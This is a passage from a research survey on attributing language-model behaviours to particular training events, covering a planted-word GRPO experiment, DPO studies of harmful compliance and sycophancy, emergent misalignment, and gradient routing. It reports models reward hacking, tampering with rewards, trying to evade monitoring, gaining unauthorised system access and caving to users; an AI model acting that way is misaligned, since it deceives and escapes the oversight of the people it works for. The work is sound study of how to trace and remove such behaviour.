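An attribution method is hard to judge on a behaviour whose cause nobody knows. In the single-author preprint *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) therefore taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT".

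The model first had 200 steps of supervised training on ten examples, then 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the responses earned a bonus reward of 8 if they contained QZXBT. The responses that got the bonus are the known cause of the model's habit of writing QZXBT, and they made up about 9% of the run's roughly 16,000 responses. Nautiyal tested for the habit on 20 new prompts that mentioned frobnitz but didn't ask for QZXBT. Three runs that differed only in their seeds produced the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of these prompts.

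Retraining in a closely matched setup, where the bonus applied throughout training, confirmed that the bonus mattered. Leaving out the bonus responses lowered the rate of QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, while leaving out the same number of other responses didn't change it on any seed. On the first seed, the model retrained without the bonus responses still produced QZXBT on about 65% of the prompts. Nautiyal attributes this remainder to the supervised examples, so reinforcement strengthened a habit the model already had.

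This supports the specificity claim for a habit that Nautiyal designed to have a concentrated cause. However, the comparison matched only the number of responses. If every response in a group earned the same reward, leaving one of them out does nothing, because it never changed the model. Matching the size of the advantages as well would have made the test fairer.

### Four times better than chance

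Nautiyal then tested whether gradient-based methods, including a version of TracIn, could find the bonus responses without retraining. Each method ranked all the responses, and Nautiyal took as many from the top as there were bonus responses. About 38–42% of these had received the bonus, more than four times the 9% expected by chance.

However, ranking by gradient size alone, with no information about QZXBT, was right 39–42% of the time and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. Because of how GRPO calculates advantages, a group changes the model only if its rewards differ, and giving a bonus to a random half of the responses makes them differ. The bonus steps therefore had larger gradients, and the targeted methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning.

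Picking responses at random from the early steps that changed the model would have beaten every attribution method on every seed, because 43–47% of the responses in those steps had received the bonus.

Within those steps, no method did noticeably better than chance. Nautiyal stored one gradient per step, so all 16 responses in a step got the same score. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have been right only 55–58% of the time.

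### Fluency, seeds and fresh responses

Nautiyal also computed a separate gradient for each response to tell them apart. The training logs held only hashes, from which the text can't be recovered, so Nautiyal used the checkpoint from step 100 to generate new responses. Nautiyal then tested whether a response containing QZXBT would score higher than one without it from the same group. The model had never trained on these responses, so the test shows whether a score can be used to detect the habit, but not whether it can be used to identify the training events that produced it.

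By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Fluency, measured by the average log-probability of a response's tokens (words or pieces of words), could therefore predict which responses contained the word. In one set of responses from the third seed, fluency ranked 72% of the pairs correctly, while the two scores based on the gradient's direction ranked 67% and 65% correctly.

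Nautiyal adjusted for fluency and compared the direction of the gradient with its size. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly, with 95% confidence intervals; chance is 0.50.

| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 (0.42–0.57) | 0.73 (0.66–0.79) |
| 1 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 0.52 (0.43–0.62) |
| 2 | 0.63 (0.57–0.69) | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) |

Someone who had run only seed 1 might have concluded that direction identifies the habit and size doesn't. With only seed 0, they would have concluded the opposite. A fresh set of responses from the same seed 1 checkpoint lowered the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is compatible with chance. The confidence intervals don't allow for this, since each covers only the variation within one set of responses.

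Nautiyal did find one signal on all three seeds. The gradient for producing only the QZXBT tokens had cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses. In a gradient for a whole response, the other tokens easily swamp these few, so scoring tokens separately may work better. But both gradients concern the same word, and the model uses the same parameters to read and write it, which could explain some of the similarity. Nautiyal treats the result as a lead rather than a validated method.

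### Checking an attribution step by step

Nautiyal turned these problems into a checklist and released code for it, called BehaviorTrace. With record-keeping and retraining added, the checklist becomes a procedure that a tester can follow for other behaviours:

1. **Save each response's text and its own gradient.** Gradients shared across a step can't separate the responses in it. Nautiyal compressed gradients to 65,536 numbers. At four bytes per number, 16,000 of these would take about 4 gigabytes.
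2. **Check that the compressed gradient covers the relevant parameters.** An earlier version of Nautiyal's code kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which represented about 43 tokens and none of those in the trigger. The corrected version adds every entry of the gradient, with a random sign, to one of 65,536 totals. This roughly preserves inner products.
3. **Build the target from real responses.** When Nautiyal instead put QZXBT artificially at the start of a reply, the cosines with the real occurrences were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. Such a target can reverse the sign of an attribution.
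4. **Calculate the chance score and the best possible score before choosing a pass mark.** If they are close together, even a perfect method will look useless.
5. **Rank the responses by gradient size alone.** A targeted method that does no better may only have found when the model was learning.
6. **Rank them by fluency, then adjust for it.** Once a habit is common, fluency can predict which responses show it. Comparing pairs with similar fluency helps, as does using a checkpoint where the habit is less common.
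7. **Repeat the analysis with several seeds and several sets of responses.** Nautiyal's conclusions changed with both.
8. **Leave out the top-ranked responses and retrain.** Compare the result with leaving out matched responses. A score can pass all the other checks and still pick out responses that had no lasting effect.

The tester should also check that each run started afresh. Nautiyal found and excluded one run that had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt. The leave-out runs were done before this check.

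The study is small and artificial. It covers one model, one algorithm and one planted word, and a text search combined with the advantages would find nearly all the bonus responses. It is therefore better evidence of how attribution misleads than of how much it could help with a behaviour that has no keyword. The problem with gradient size depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it may differ under PPO.

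### A harmful habit traced to mislabelled pairs

Some of the best evidence on behaviours that nobody deliberately trained in comes from direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Leave-out retraining is simple because the pairs are fixed before training starts. But DPO has no rollouts or explicit rewards, so its results bear on the historical claim only by analogy.

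Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. Before DPO, the model almost never complied with the harmful requests in their test. Afterwards, it complied about 7.6% of the time when the request came with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit.

Their method compares changes in the network's activations:

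$$\text{score}(d) = \cos\big(\bar a(r_{\text{after}}) - \bar a(r_{\text{before}}),\; \bar a(r_d^{+}) - \bar a(r_d^{-})\big)$$

Here ā is the average activation at one layer when the pre-DPO model reads a prompt and response. The first difference is between the post-DPO and pre-DPO models' responses, averaged over 150 prompts that reveal the behaviour. The second is between the preferred and rejected responses in training pair d. A pair scores highly if its difference points in the same direction as the change in behaviour.

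Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs from the 378,341 in the dataset and repeated the DPO training. They did the same with rankings from a gradient method and from a language model that rated how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one:

| Harmful responses after removing | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
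| Top pairs by gradient | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Top pairs by activation | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Top pairs by toxicity rating | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The error estimates cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Still, the three random removals gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall to 2.9%.

These results support both specificity and similarity. Removing the 3,000 pairs with the highest toxicity ratings, less than 1% of the data, more than halved the behaviour. That ranking uses the pairs' content and not the change in the trained model's activations, so the attribution method didn't create the resemblance between the pairs. The top-ranked pairs were also obviously faulty, because the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

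Swapping the labels of the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by activation lowered the rate further, to 1.7%. But swapping those of 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0%, so part of the reduction did not depend on choosing the right pairs.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The same attribution method failed on another behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The study used 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to an order to admit the mistake. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO.

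They found almost nothing in the data that could have taught this directly. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded the model for giving up a correct answer. Preferred responses didn't agree with users more often than rejected ones did. When exactly one response in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

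The cause seems to have been a difference between the models that wrote the responses. In 125,000 of the pairs, a large Qwen3 model had written the preferred response and a very small one had written the rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. When one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, DPO can in effect reward whatever distinguishes the two. It seems to have passed on the large model's tendency to give in through conversations in which that tendency never appeared.

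Retraining gives strong evidence for this explanation. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. The prompts and responses were identical, so only the direction of the preference can explain the difference. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the log-ratio of the writers' own rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

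Removing the pairs that Xiao and Aranguri's method ranked highest, up to 60,000 of them, did not reduce the behaviour. On its own, this is weak evidence about whether some pairs mattered more than others, because about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs are enough to produce the full effect, and far more than 75,000 remained. In a more informative test, Blank and colleagues trained one model on 25,000 pairs that a separate method had selected as most likely to teach sycophancy, and another on 25,000 random pairs. With OLMo 3's normal settings, the two models were equally sycophantic.

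The cause is spread across so many pairs that it counts against specificity. A tester who had defined "a few" as 1% of the pairs, or even 20%, would have to record a failure. Whether the pairs are similar depends on the measure. All 125,000 are alike in who wrote the responses, but their content has little in common.

The result is also a problem for the idea that reinforcement ties an influence to the contexts in which it occurred, because training on conversations without objections changed how the model responds to objections. A shard theorist could reply that DPO was making the model more like the large Qwen3 model in general, which is closer to imitation than to the baby learning to reach for juice. But Blank and colleagues found that imitating the preferred responses produced less than half the increase, so the contrast with the rejected responses mattered too.

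Other evidence suggests that "sycophancy" covers several influences with different histories. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested checkpoints of open models on three sycophancy benchmarks and found that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had already established much of the behaviour, and that preference training often added little or nothing. The benchmarks, taken from earlier work, measured sycophancy in a single exchange, whereas Blank and colleagues measured whether a model gives in after an objection, so the findings needn't conflict. Blank and colleagues themselves saw their measure fall slightly during preference training in another model, Tülu 3, whose developers had drawn the preferred responses from a varied pool of models.

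*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the pressure to agree in three preference datasets varied with the topic, whether the user's claim was valid, and how open the user was to disagreement. The pressure was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. A tester should therefore trace a narrow behaviour, such as giving up a correct answer, rather than sycophancy in general.

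### Personas that were there already

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as subtly harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for its origins in the text models were trained on before fine-tuning. They compared good and bad fine-tuned versions of four open models and identified internal features that were more active in the bad versions, including features related to evil characters, sarcasm and manipulation.

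Steering along a single feature could make a well-behaved model misaligned. In the largest model, steering made up to 62% of responses misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned. The computations therefore existed before the harmful fine-tuning, which mainly made them more active. This doesn't show that they came from pretraining, because all four models had already been post-trained as assistants.

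Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers reformatted them as responses. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents caused misalignment in up to 10.4% of responses. Pairs based on random documents caused it in only 4.0% under the same settings, so the documents' content mattered, but so did the format or the machine-written style.

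These experiments added data to finished models, and nobody repeated pretraining without the documents. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational, and they don't know whether the four models ever saw these documents. They used only supervised training, so the study is evidence about which influences exist before reinforcement but not about which rewards strengthen them.

Reinforcement can strengthen such influences too. In work that Nautiyal cites, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can amplify emergent misalignment even when the rewards look harmless. They also needed about 100 supervised examples before GRPO could teach the behaviour, much as Nautiyal needed ten for QZXBT. A tester should therefore measure the behaviour before the supervised examples, after them and after reinforcement, to avoid attributing to reinforcement what the examples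 taught.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Developers have records that outsiders lack, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of how a developer used such records. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. Later models mentioned goblins and other creatures even more often.

The first clue was that the goblin mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. It produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. Its instructions asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference without any effect of reward.

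OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, as it favoured outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task helps rule out that the reward merely favoured tasks where goblins were more likely to come up.

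The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. A reward that favoured whimsical language everywhere could have produced the same pattern, though OpenAI's comparison pointed to the Nerdy reward. The habit could also spread through supervised training, because OpenAI reused model outputs as training data. A search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples with creature words, so by then the habit's history included imitation of the model's own earlier outputs as well as reward.

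This is good evidence that the Nerdy reward strengthened the habit, but OpenAI reports no controlled retraining. It removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The fall in goblin mentions after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality doesn't test the effect of training either, because users stopped getting responses in that style. Two short training runs, identical except for the Nerdy reward, would show how much of the habit the reward caused.

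An earlier OpenAI account is less conclusive. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) links the sycophancy to several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an "early assessment" and didn't report retraining the model with individual changes removed. Returning to the previous version showed that something in the update was responsible, but didn't identify which change.

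If the changes matter only in combination, no single reward has its own share of the effect. Suppose two changes together raise sycophancy by 10 points, but neither does anything alone. Leaving out either one removes all 10 points, so adding the two results gives 20.

### Training on environments that reward cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by tampering with a test instead of solving the problem. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research, and concluded that the model was seeking reward within the current episode.

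Choosing the environments in advance gives stronger evidence than searching for a cause afterwards. The result supports the claim that rewarding a model for many hacks can lead to harmful actions elsewhere. But the result is for all 80 environments together, so it doesn't show which ones caused the effect. Training more models on different subsets would show whether a few environments account for most of it.

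*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose when models began to hack their rewards, and didn't rise in runs that never learned to hack. This is consistent with hacking causing the misalignment, but the runs weren't assigned to hack or not to hack, so whatever led some of them to discover hacking might also have affected their other behaviour.

In the same work, some models were rewarded for hacking during training under prompts that presented it as acceptable. These models later showed about as little misalignment elsewhere as models that had never learned to hack. The effect of rewarding hacking on later behaviour therefore depended on whether the prompt permitted it, and grouping reinforcement events only by the rewarded action would miss this difference. This fits shard theory's emphasis on context better than the sycophancy result does.

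Outsiders can test some of this with the code, data and checkpoints released with *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up to a 2025 Anthropic paper on reward hacking in production training. They could find out when hacking and misalignment appear, then restart training from just before that point with the hacked rewards removed.

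Explanations of real incidents are usually less specific. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of such behaviour. The experiments on reward hacking make this plausible, but the explanation could cover thousands of quite different reinforcement events.

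Sometimes a model behaves badly because of reinforcement it never received. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes the harmful actions that Claude 4 models took in tests, where they worked as agents with tools, mainly to a gap in alignment training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of harmful actions fell only slightly before levelling off, so the behaviour was already present when this training began. Ranking the chat records by their influence would still have put some of them at the top, although none of them had created the behaviour.

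## Linking reinforcement events to parts of the network

The attributions so far mostly explain behaviours, such as heading for cheese or giving in to an objection. Pope and Turner's definition is about computations, so it also requires that the reinforcement events formed the part of the network that now drives the behaviour.

Suppose two components make a maze agent more likely to turn towards cheese. Component A adds 1.0 to the log-odds of turning and existed before reinforcement learning began. Component B adds 0.5 and grew during reinforcement learning. A tester retrains the agent without the cheese rewards, and the log-odds fall by 0.5. The tester also finds A in the finished network and shows that it steers the agent. Both findings are correct, but the tester would be wrong to conclude from them that the cheese rewards built A.

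### From a component back to its events

A component-level test starts with a candidate, such as a neuron, a channel or a direction in the network's activations. A probe can suggest a candidate, but the tester should then switch it off or amplify it and check whether the agent's choices shift, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses interventions in this way to separate the features that a probe reads from those that drive behaviour.

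The size of that shift can then serve as the attribution target:

$$f_c(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta^{-c}(a \mid s)$$

The second term is the log-probability of the same action with component c switched off. Attribution methods need little change to handle such a target. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, states the classical influence formula for any measurable property of a network, not only its loss.

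The component's activity would be a simpler target, but it can miss important events. Suppose a component's effect is the product of how strongly it responds to cheese, initially 1, and how strongly it pushes the agent left, initially 0.2. One event raises the response by 0.5, and another raises the push by 0.5. The first event alone raises the effect from 0.2 to 0.3, and the second alone raises it to 0.7. Yet the second would score zero if activity were the target, because it doesn't change the activity. Together the events raise the effect by 0.85, which is more than the 0.6 total of their separate increases.

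The last step is to replace the top-scoring events with matched ones, retrain, and measure the component again alongside others that had a similar effect on decisions. If the original events formed the component, it should weaken more than the others. Retraining should start from a saved checkpoint, because in a network with new random weights a different channel may perform the same function. Even then, the tester should look for the component by its function as well as its old position.

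The closest published version of this procedure concerns pretraining. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw information from earlier tokens. They focused mainly on induction heads, which help the model continue a repeated sequence. They located the heads with a standard score, then used an influence function to rank training samples by their effect on each head's parameters.

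Chen and colleagues repeated the relevant part of training with up to 10% of the samples removed or duplicated. In models of 14 to 160 million parameters, removing the top-ranked samples delayed or suppressed the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random samples had almost no effect. In the smallest model, the top samples for one induction head overlapped heavily with those for other induction heads, but not with those for heads that do something else. Separation predicts this kind of pattern, though here it was found in components instead of behaviours.

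However, the models ended up with similar head scores whether or not the researchers changed the data. The heads even developed somewhat when the researchers blocked the updates from a random 95% of samples. The top samples therefore affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed, and the finished heads don't counterfactually depend on them. The method also considers only the head's own parameters, so it can't credit samples that built the earlier layers the head relies on.

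Researchers don't always know which component to trace. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead fitted a simple formula that uses 75 internal features to predict whether a 3-billion-parameter model will refuse a request. They estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the formula's weights. Many examples affected several features, and some had their largest effect on a feature they weren't meant to change. Retraining without such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, so the estimates were informative.

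The formula was a poor model of refusal, though. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always giving the more common answer. An example could change the formula a lot without much effect on the computation that determines refusal.

### Drori's proposal: clustering the updates

Drori's 2025 proposal, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, instead starts from the updates and looks for components among them. It replaces the vague terms in Pope and Turner's definition with measurable ones, though Drori acknowledges that the choices are somewhat arbitrary. A contextually activated computation becomes a direction in parameter space, which specifies a relative change to every parameter. A reinforcement event becomes one update, and two updates count as similar if they belong to the same cluster.

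An update should be able to belong to several clusters, because one batch can contain both juice and dogs. Drori therefore suggests using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its inputs from a few ingredients. Its encoder gives each update a list of strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results:

$$\Delta\theta_t \approx \sum_j c_{tj}\, d_j$$

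Here c is the strength of direction d in update t. Training the autoencoder reduces the error in the rebuilt updates while penalising the use of many directions. In the toy agent with a juice weight and a dog weight, the updates might be (0.4, 0), (0, −0.3) and (0.4, −0.3). An autoencoder could rebuild all three from the directions (1, 0) and (0, −1), using both for the last update. The updates that use a direction form its cluster, and Drori calls each direction a shard.

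This defines "similar" without relying on anyone's opinion of the events, but it guarantees only the historical half of the original definition. A direction could appear in many updates yet have no effect on the agent's decisions, or later training could undo it. To check the functional half, a tester should add the direction to the finished network's parameters, or subtract it, and see whether behaviour changes only in some contexts.

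Averaging over a large batch is also a problem, because nearly every update then contains the same mixture of events, and the autoencoder may learn that mixture as a single direction. If 30% of episodes involve juice, their share of a 64-episode batch has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. In batches of 9,600, the size Elliott and colleagues used, it is about half a point. Optimisers such as Adam mix events further by blending each gradient with earlier ones. Using gradients from single episodes would help, although the tester would then be clustering contributions to updates instead of the updates themselves.

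Drori identifies three practical obstacles:

- **Storage.** For a model with 1 billion parameters, one update takes 2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 updates take 20 terabytes. Both of Drori's remedies would help. Studying only 10 million of the parameters would cut this to 200 gigabytes, and so would training the autoencoder during the run on just the 100 most recent updates. But the autoencoder might then forget directions that mattered only early on, which is awkward for a study of history.
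- **The size of the autoencoder.** With 1,000 directions, the encoder and decoder for this model would need about 2 trillion parameters between them. Drori's remedy is to store each direction in a compressed, low-rank form. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, a direction has a million entries, but a rank-one direction is the product of a column and a row and takes only 2,000 numbers.
- **Sparsity.** It may take too many directions to rebuild an update accurately. Drori hopes that around 100 at a time will be enough, as with ordinary sparse autoencoders. He cites the finding that reinforcement learning changes few of a language model's parameters, and the common expectation that it mostly strengthens or suppresses existing circuits.

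### Splitting a network's parameters into components

Drori's idea of a computation as a direction in parameter space comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's parameters into a sum of components. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, requires that the components add up to the original network, that each input need as few of them as possible, and that each component be as simple as possible. The first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more robust successor, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, but demonstrated it only on models slightly larger than those used for APD. The low-rank compression that Drori suggests comes from a related method, L3D.

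Goodfire's newer method, VPD, extends this approach to language models, searching their parameters for simple pieces. People still disagree about whether language models contain suitable pieces. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announces the latest work in this line, one commenter suspects that the most important circuits are active on many tokens. If so, most inputs would need many components.

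These methods don't use a network's training history, so they are a good independent check on Drori's proposal. Researchers could use SPD to find components in the finished network, use an autoencoder to find directions in the updates, and compare the two. If they matched much better than random directions of the same kind, this would be evidence that particular groups of updates built particular computations.

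### The nearest attempts

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full proposal. A forerunner, *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, recorded a network's gradients over about 2,000 steps as it learned to recognise handwritten digits. It then applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in the data. On average, only 92.5 directions had a singular value at least a tenth of the largest. The post suggests several interpretations of these directions, including that they might correspond to shards.

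A commenter pointed out that the small number of large directions might simply reflect shrinking gradients. Suppose 1,000 updates point in 1,000 unrelated directions, and the nth update has size 1/n. The cut-off, a tenth of the largest update's size, would count the first ten directions and miss the other 990. Another commenter had found just five large directions in a network that learned modular addition, but most of them were still hard to interpret.

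The post also proposed applying the method to the cheese-seeking maze agent. Its author expected the directions behind corner-seeking to appear in earlier updates than those behind cheese-seeking, and planned to remove the cheese-seeking directions to see whether the agent stopped going for the cheese. This would have tested both when the directions formed and whether they drive the behavior, but the post reports no such experiment.

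The most developed method similar to Drori's proposal uses supervised learning. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) computed a gradient for each of 5,000 examples used to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model. The gradients were easy to store because the fine-tuning had changed only 2.2 million added parameters and Rosser compressed each gradient to 6,800 numbers. Rosser then used a sparse method similar to an autoencoder to find 500 directions.

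Only 43 of the 500 directions had a coherence above 0.1, where coherence is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the examples that used a direction most. The most coherent directions corresponded to kinds of task, such as correcting grammar or doing simple arithmetic, rather than to subjects such as history or science. If reinforcement learning gives similar results, updates might cluster by what the agent does rather than by the goal it pursues.

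Rosser also added some of the directions to the model's parameters. Adding one of them raised the share of responses with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. The increase is stronger evidence than the decrease because almost any large disturbance might stop a model from writing lists, and Rosser compared the results only with the unchanged model, not with random directions. This direction had a coherence of 0.103, which is low, so a tester who kept only the tightest clusters would have missed the direction with the largest effect.

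The gradients in this study show how each example would change the model, not how it actually changed the model during training. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) examined the changes made by reinforcement learning and found that their main directions drifted more between steps 20 and 80 in a model that learned to hack its rewards than in one that didn't. But it analysed the total change up to each checkpoint, so it doesn't separate the effects of different groups of events.

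### How few parameters reinforcement learning changes

Drori's hope about sparsity is based on a finding by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared public language models before and after reinforcement learning, counting DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning. It left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters unchanged, to within 0.00001, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

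They then repeated two training runs while allowing updates only to the parameters that had changed in the original run. The new models matched or beat the originals on the tests, and every parameter was within 0.0001 of its counterpart in the original model. The changed parameters were spread across many layers, and the changes to most weight matrices were nearly full-rank, so no small set of rank-one matrices could reproduce them exactly.

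Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. The gradients are dense, so they push most parameters at least slightly. But language models usually store each parameter in a two-byte format, and according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value is too small to alter the stored number. For a parameter of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. If each update moves the parameter by 0.000003, a typical learning rate for this kind of training, the stored value changes only after about 26 updates in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the parameters, in which these small updates add up.

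Rounding affects supervised fine-tuning too. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accounted for the number format and still found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. Supervised training on the model's own responses also changed few parameters, while DPO on unfamiliar responses changed more than 90%.

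The size of the "subnetwork" depends on what counts as a change and on how long training lasts. *PRISM* (2026) counted parameters that changed by more than 1%. In the most affected type of matrix, these made up 5.7% of the parameters in one model and 8.5% in another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted parameters that changed by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the parameters in the same matrix, and found no such parameters in a fully fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of changed parameters grows as training continues.

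Even a reliably small subnetwork wouldn't show that an agent has separate influences. Five per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million parameters, enough to hold many influences, whether separate or entangled. The count of changed parameters also covers the whole training run, so it doesn't show which events changed which parameters.

Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of different runs gives some reason to doubt that the location of the changes reflects particular events. Two runs on the same data with different seeds shared about 1.65 times as many changed parameters as chance would predict, and two runs on different data shared about 1.83 times as many. The ratios aren't strictly comparable because the runs changed different numbers of parameters, but they suggest that where training changes a model depends a lot on the starting model. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026)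 argues that reinforcement learning works about as well when it can change only a randomly chosen subset of parameters. If so, the parameters that usually change may not be special.

Drori's autoencoder also needs a different kind of sparsity, in which each update combines only a few directions. An update that changes few parameters can still combine many directions, and a single direction can involve every parameter. The near-full rank of the changes may still be compatible with his compressed directions. If a matrix of changes has one singular value of 10 and 99 of 0.1, its rank is 100, but a single rank-one component accounts for 99% of the squared change. This could reconcile the result with *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), which describes the changes as low-rank.

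### A network built to have a known history

A method for linking reinforcement events to network components needs a positive control, a case where the right answer is known. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler, Turner and colleagues, 2024) provides a good candidate. Gradient routing blocks parts of the gradient during training so that selected data can update only selected parameters. The whole network still takes part in the agent's decisions.

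In one reinforcement learning experiment, an agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond and a ghost. Its network had two sections, called experts, and a gate that set how much weight each received. If the overseer could see that an episode had ended at the diamond, the update changed the diamond expert but not the ghost expert, and trained the gate to use the diamond expert. Episodes seen to end at the ghost did the same for the ghost expert. When the overseer couldn't see where an episode had ended, the update was ordinary.

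After training, the researchers could steer the agent towards diamonds by using only the diamond expert. This partly worked even when the overseer could see only 1% of the squares. At 5%, the agent did about as well as agents from the comparison methods with six times as much oversight. The experts therefore drove the agent's decisions, and the researchers knew which labelled episodes had trained each expert.

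The cleanest control is to train the agent with every square visible, so that no ordinary updates blur the division. Someone who doesn't know the labels would then locate the components and rank the episodes by their effect on each. The top episodes for the ghost expert should be those that ended at the ghost, and leaving them out should weaken that expert much more than the diamond expert. The ranking must use the gradients after blocking, because unblocked gradients would credit episodes with changes that never happened. Later episodes should stay fixed at first, because otherwise an agent with a weaker ghost expert would soon visit different squares and give the diamond expert different data.

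The tester should also train the same network without routing. If the method finds an equally neat division there, it may be detecting the two-part design rather than the training history. Passing both tests would show that the method can recognise separate influences, but not that ordinary training produces them.

The same agent is small enough to make Drori's proposal practical to test. It has only 273,000 parameters, so storing its 20,000 updates would take about 22 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, and an autoencoder with 100 directions would need about 55 million parameters. Because each update covered at least 500 episodes, the tester should split the batches into small random groups and store a gradient for each group. With routing, some of the autoencoder's directions should lie mainly in the diamond expert and others mainly in the ghost expert.

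Researchers have since applied gradient routing to larger models. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), again including Turner, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on by rewriting the test. They added two small sets of parameters, one to keep and one to discard. A monitor flagged the most obvious kind of cheating, and flagged responses updated only the discard set.

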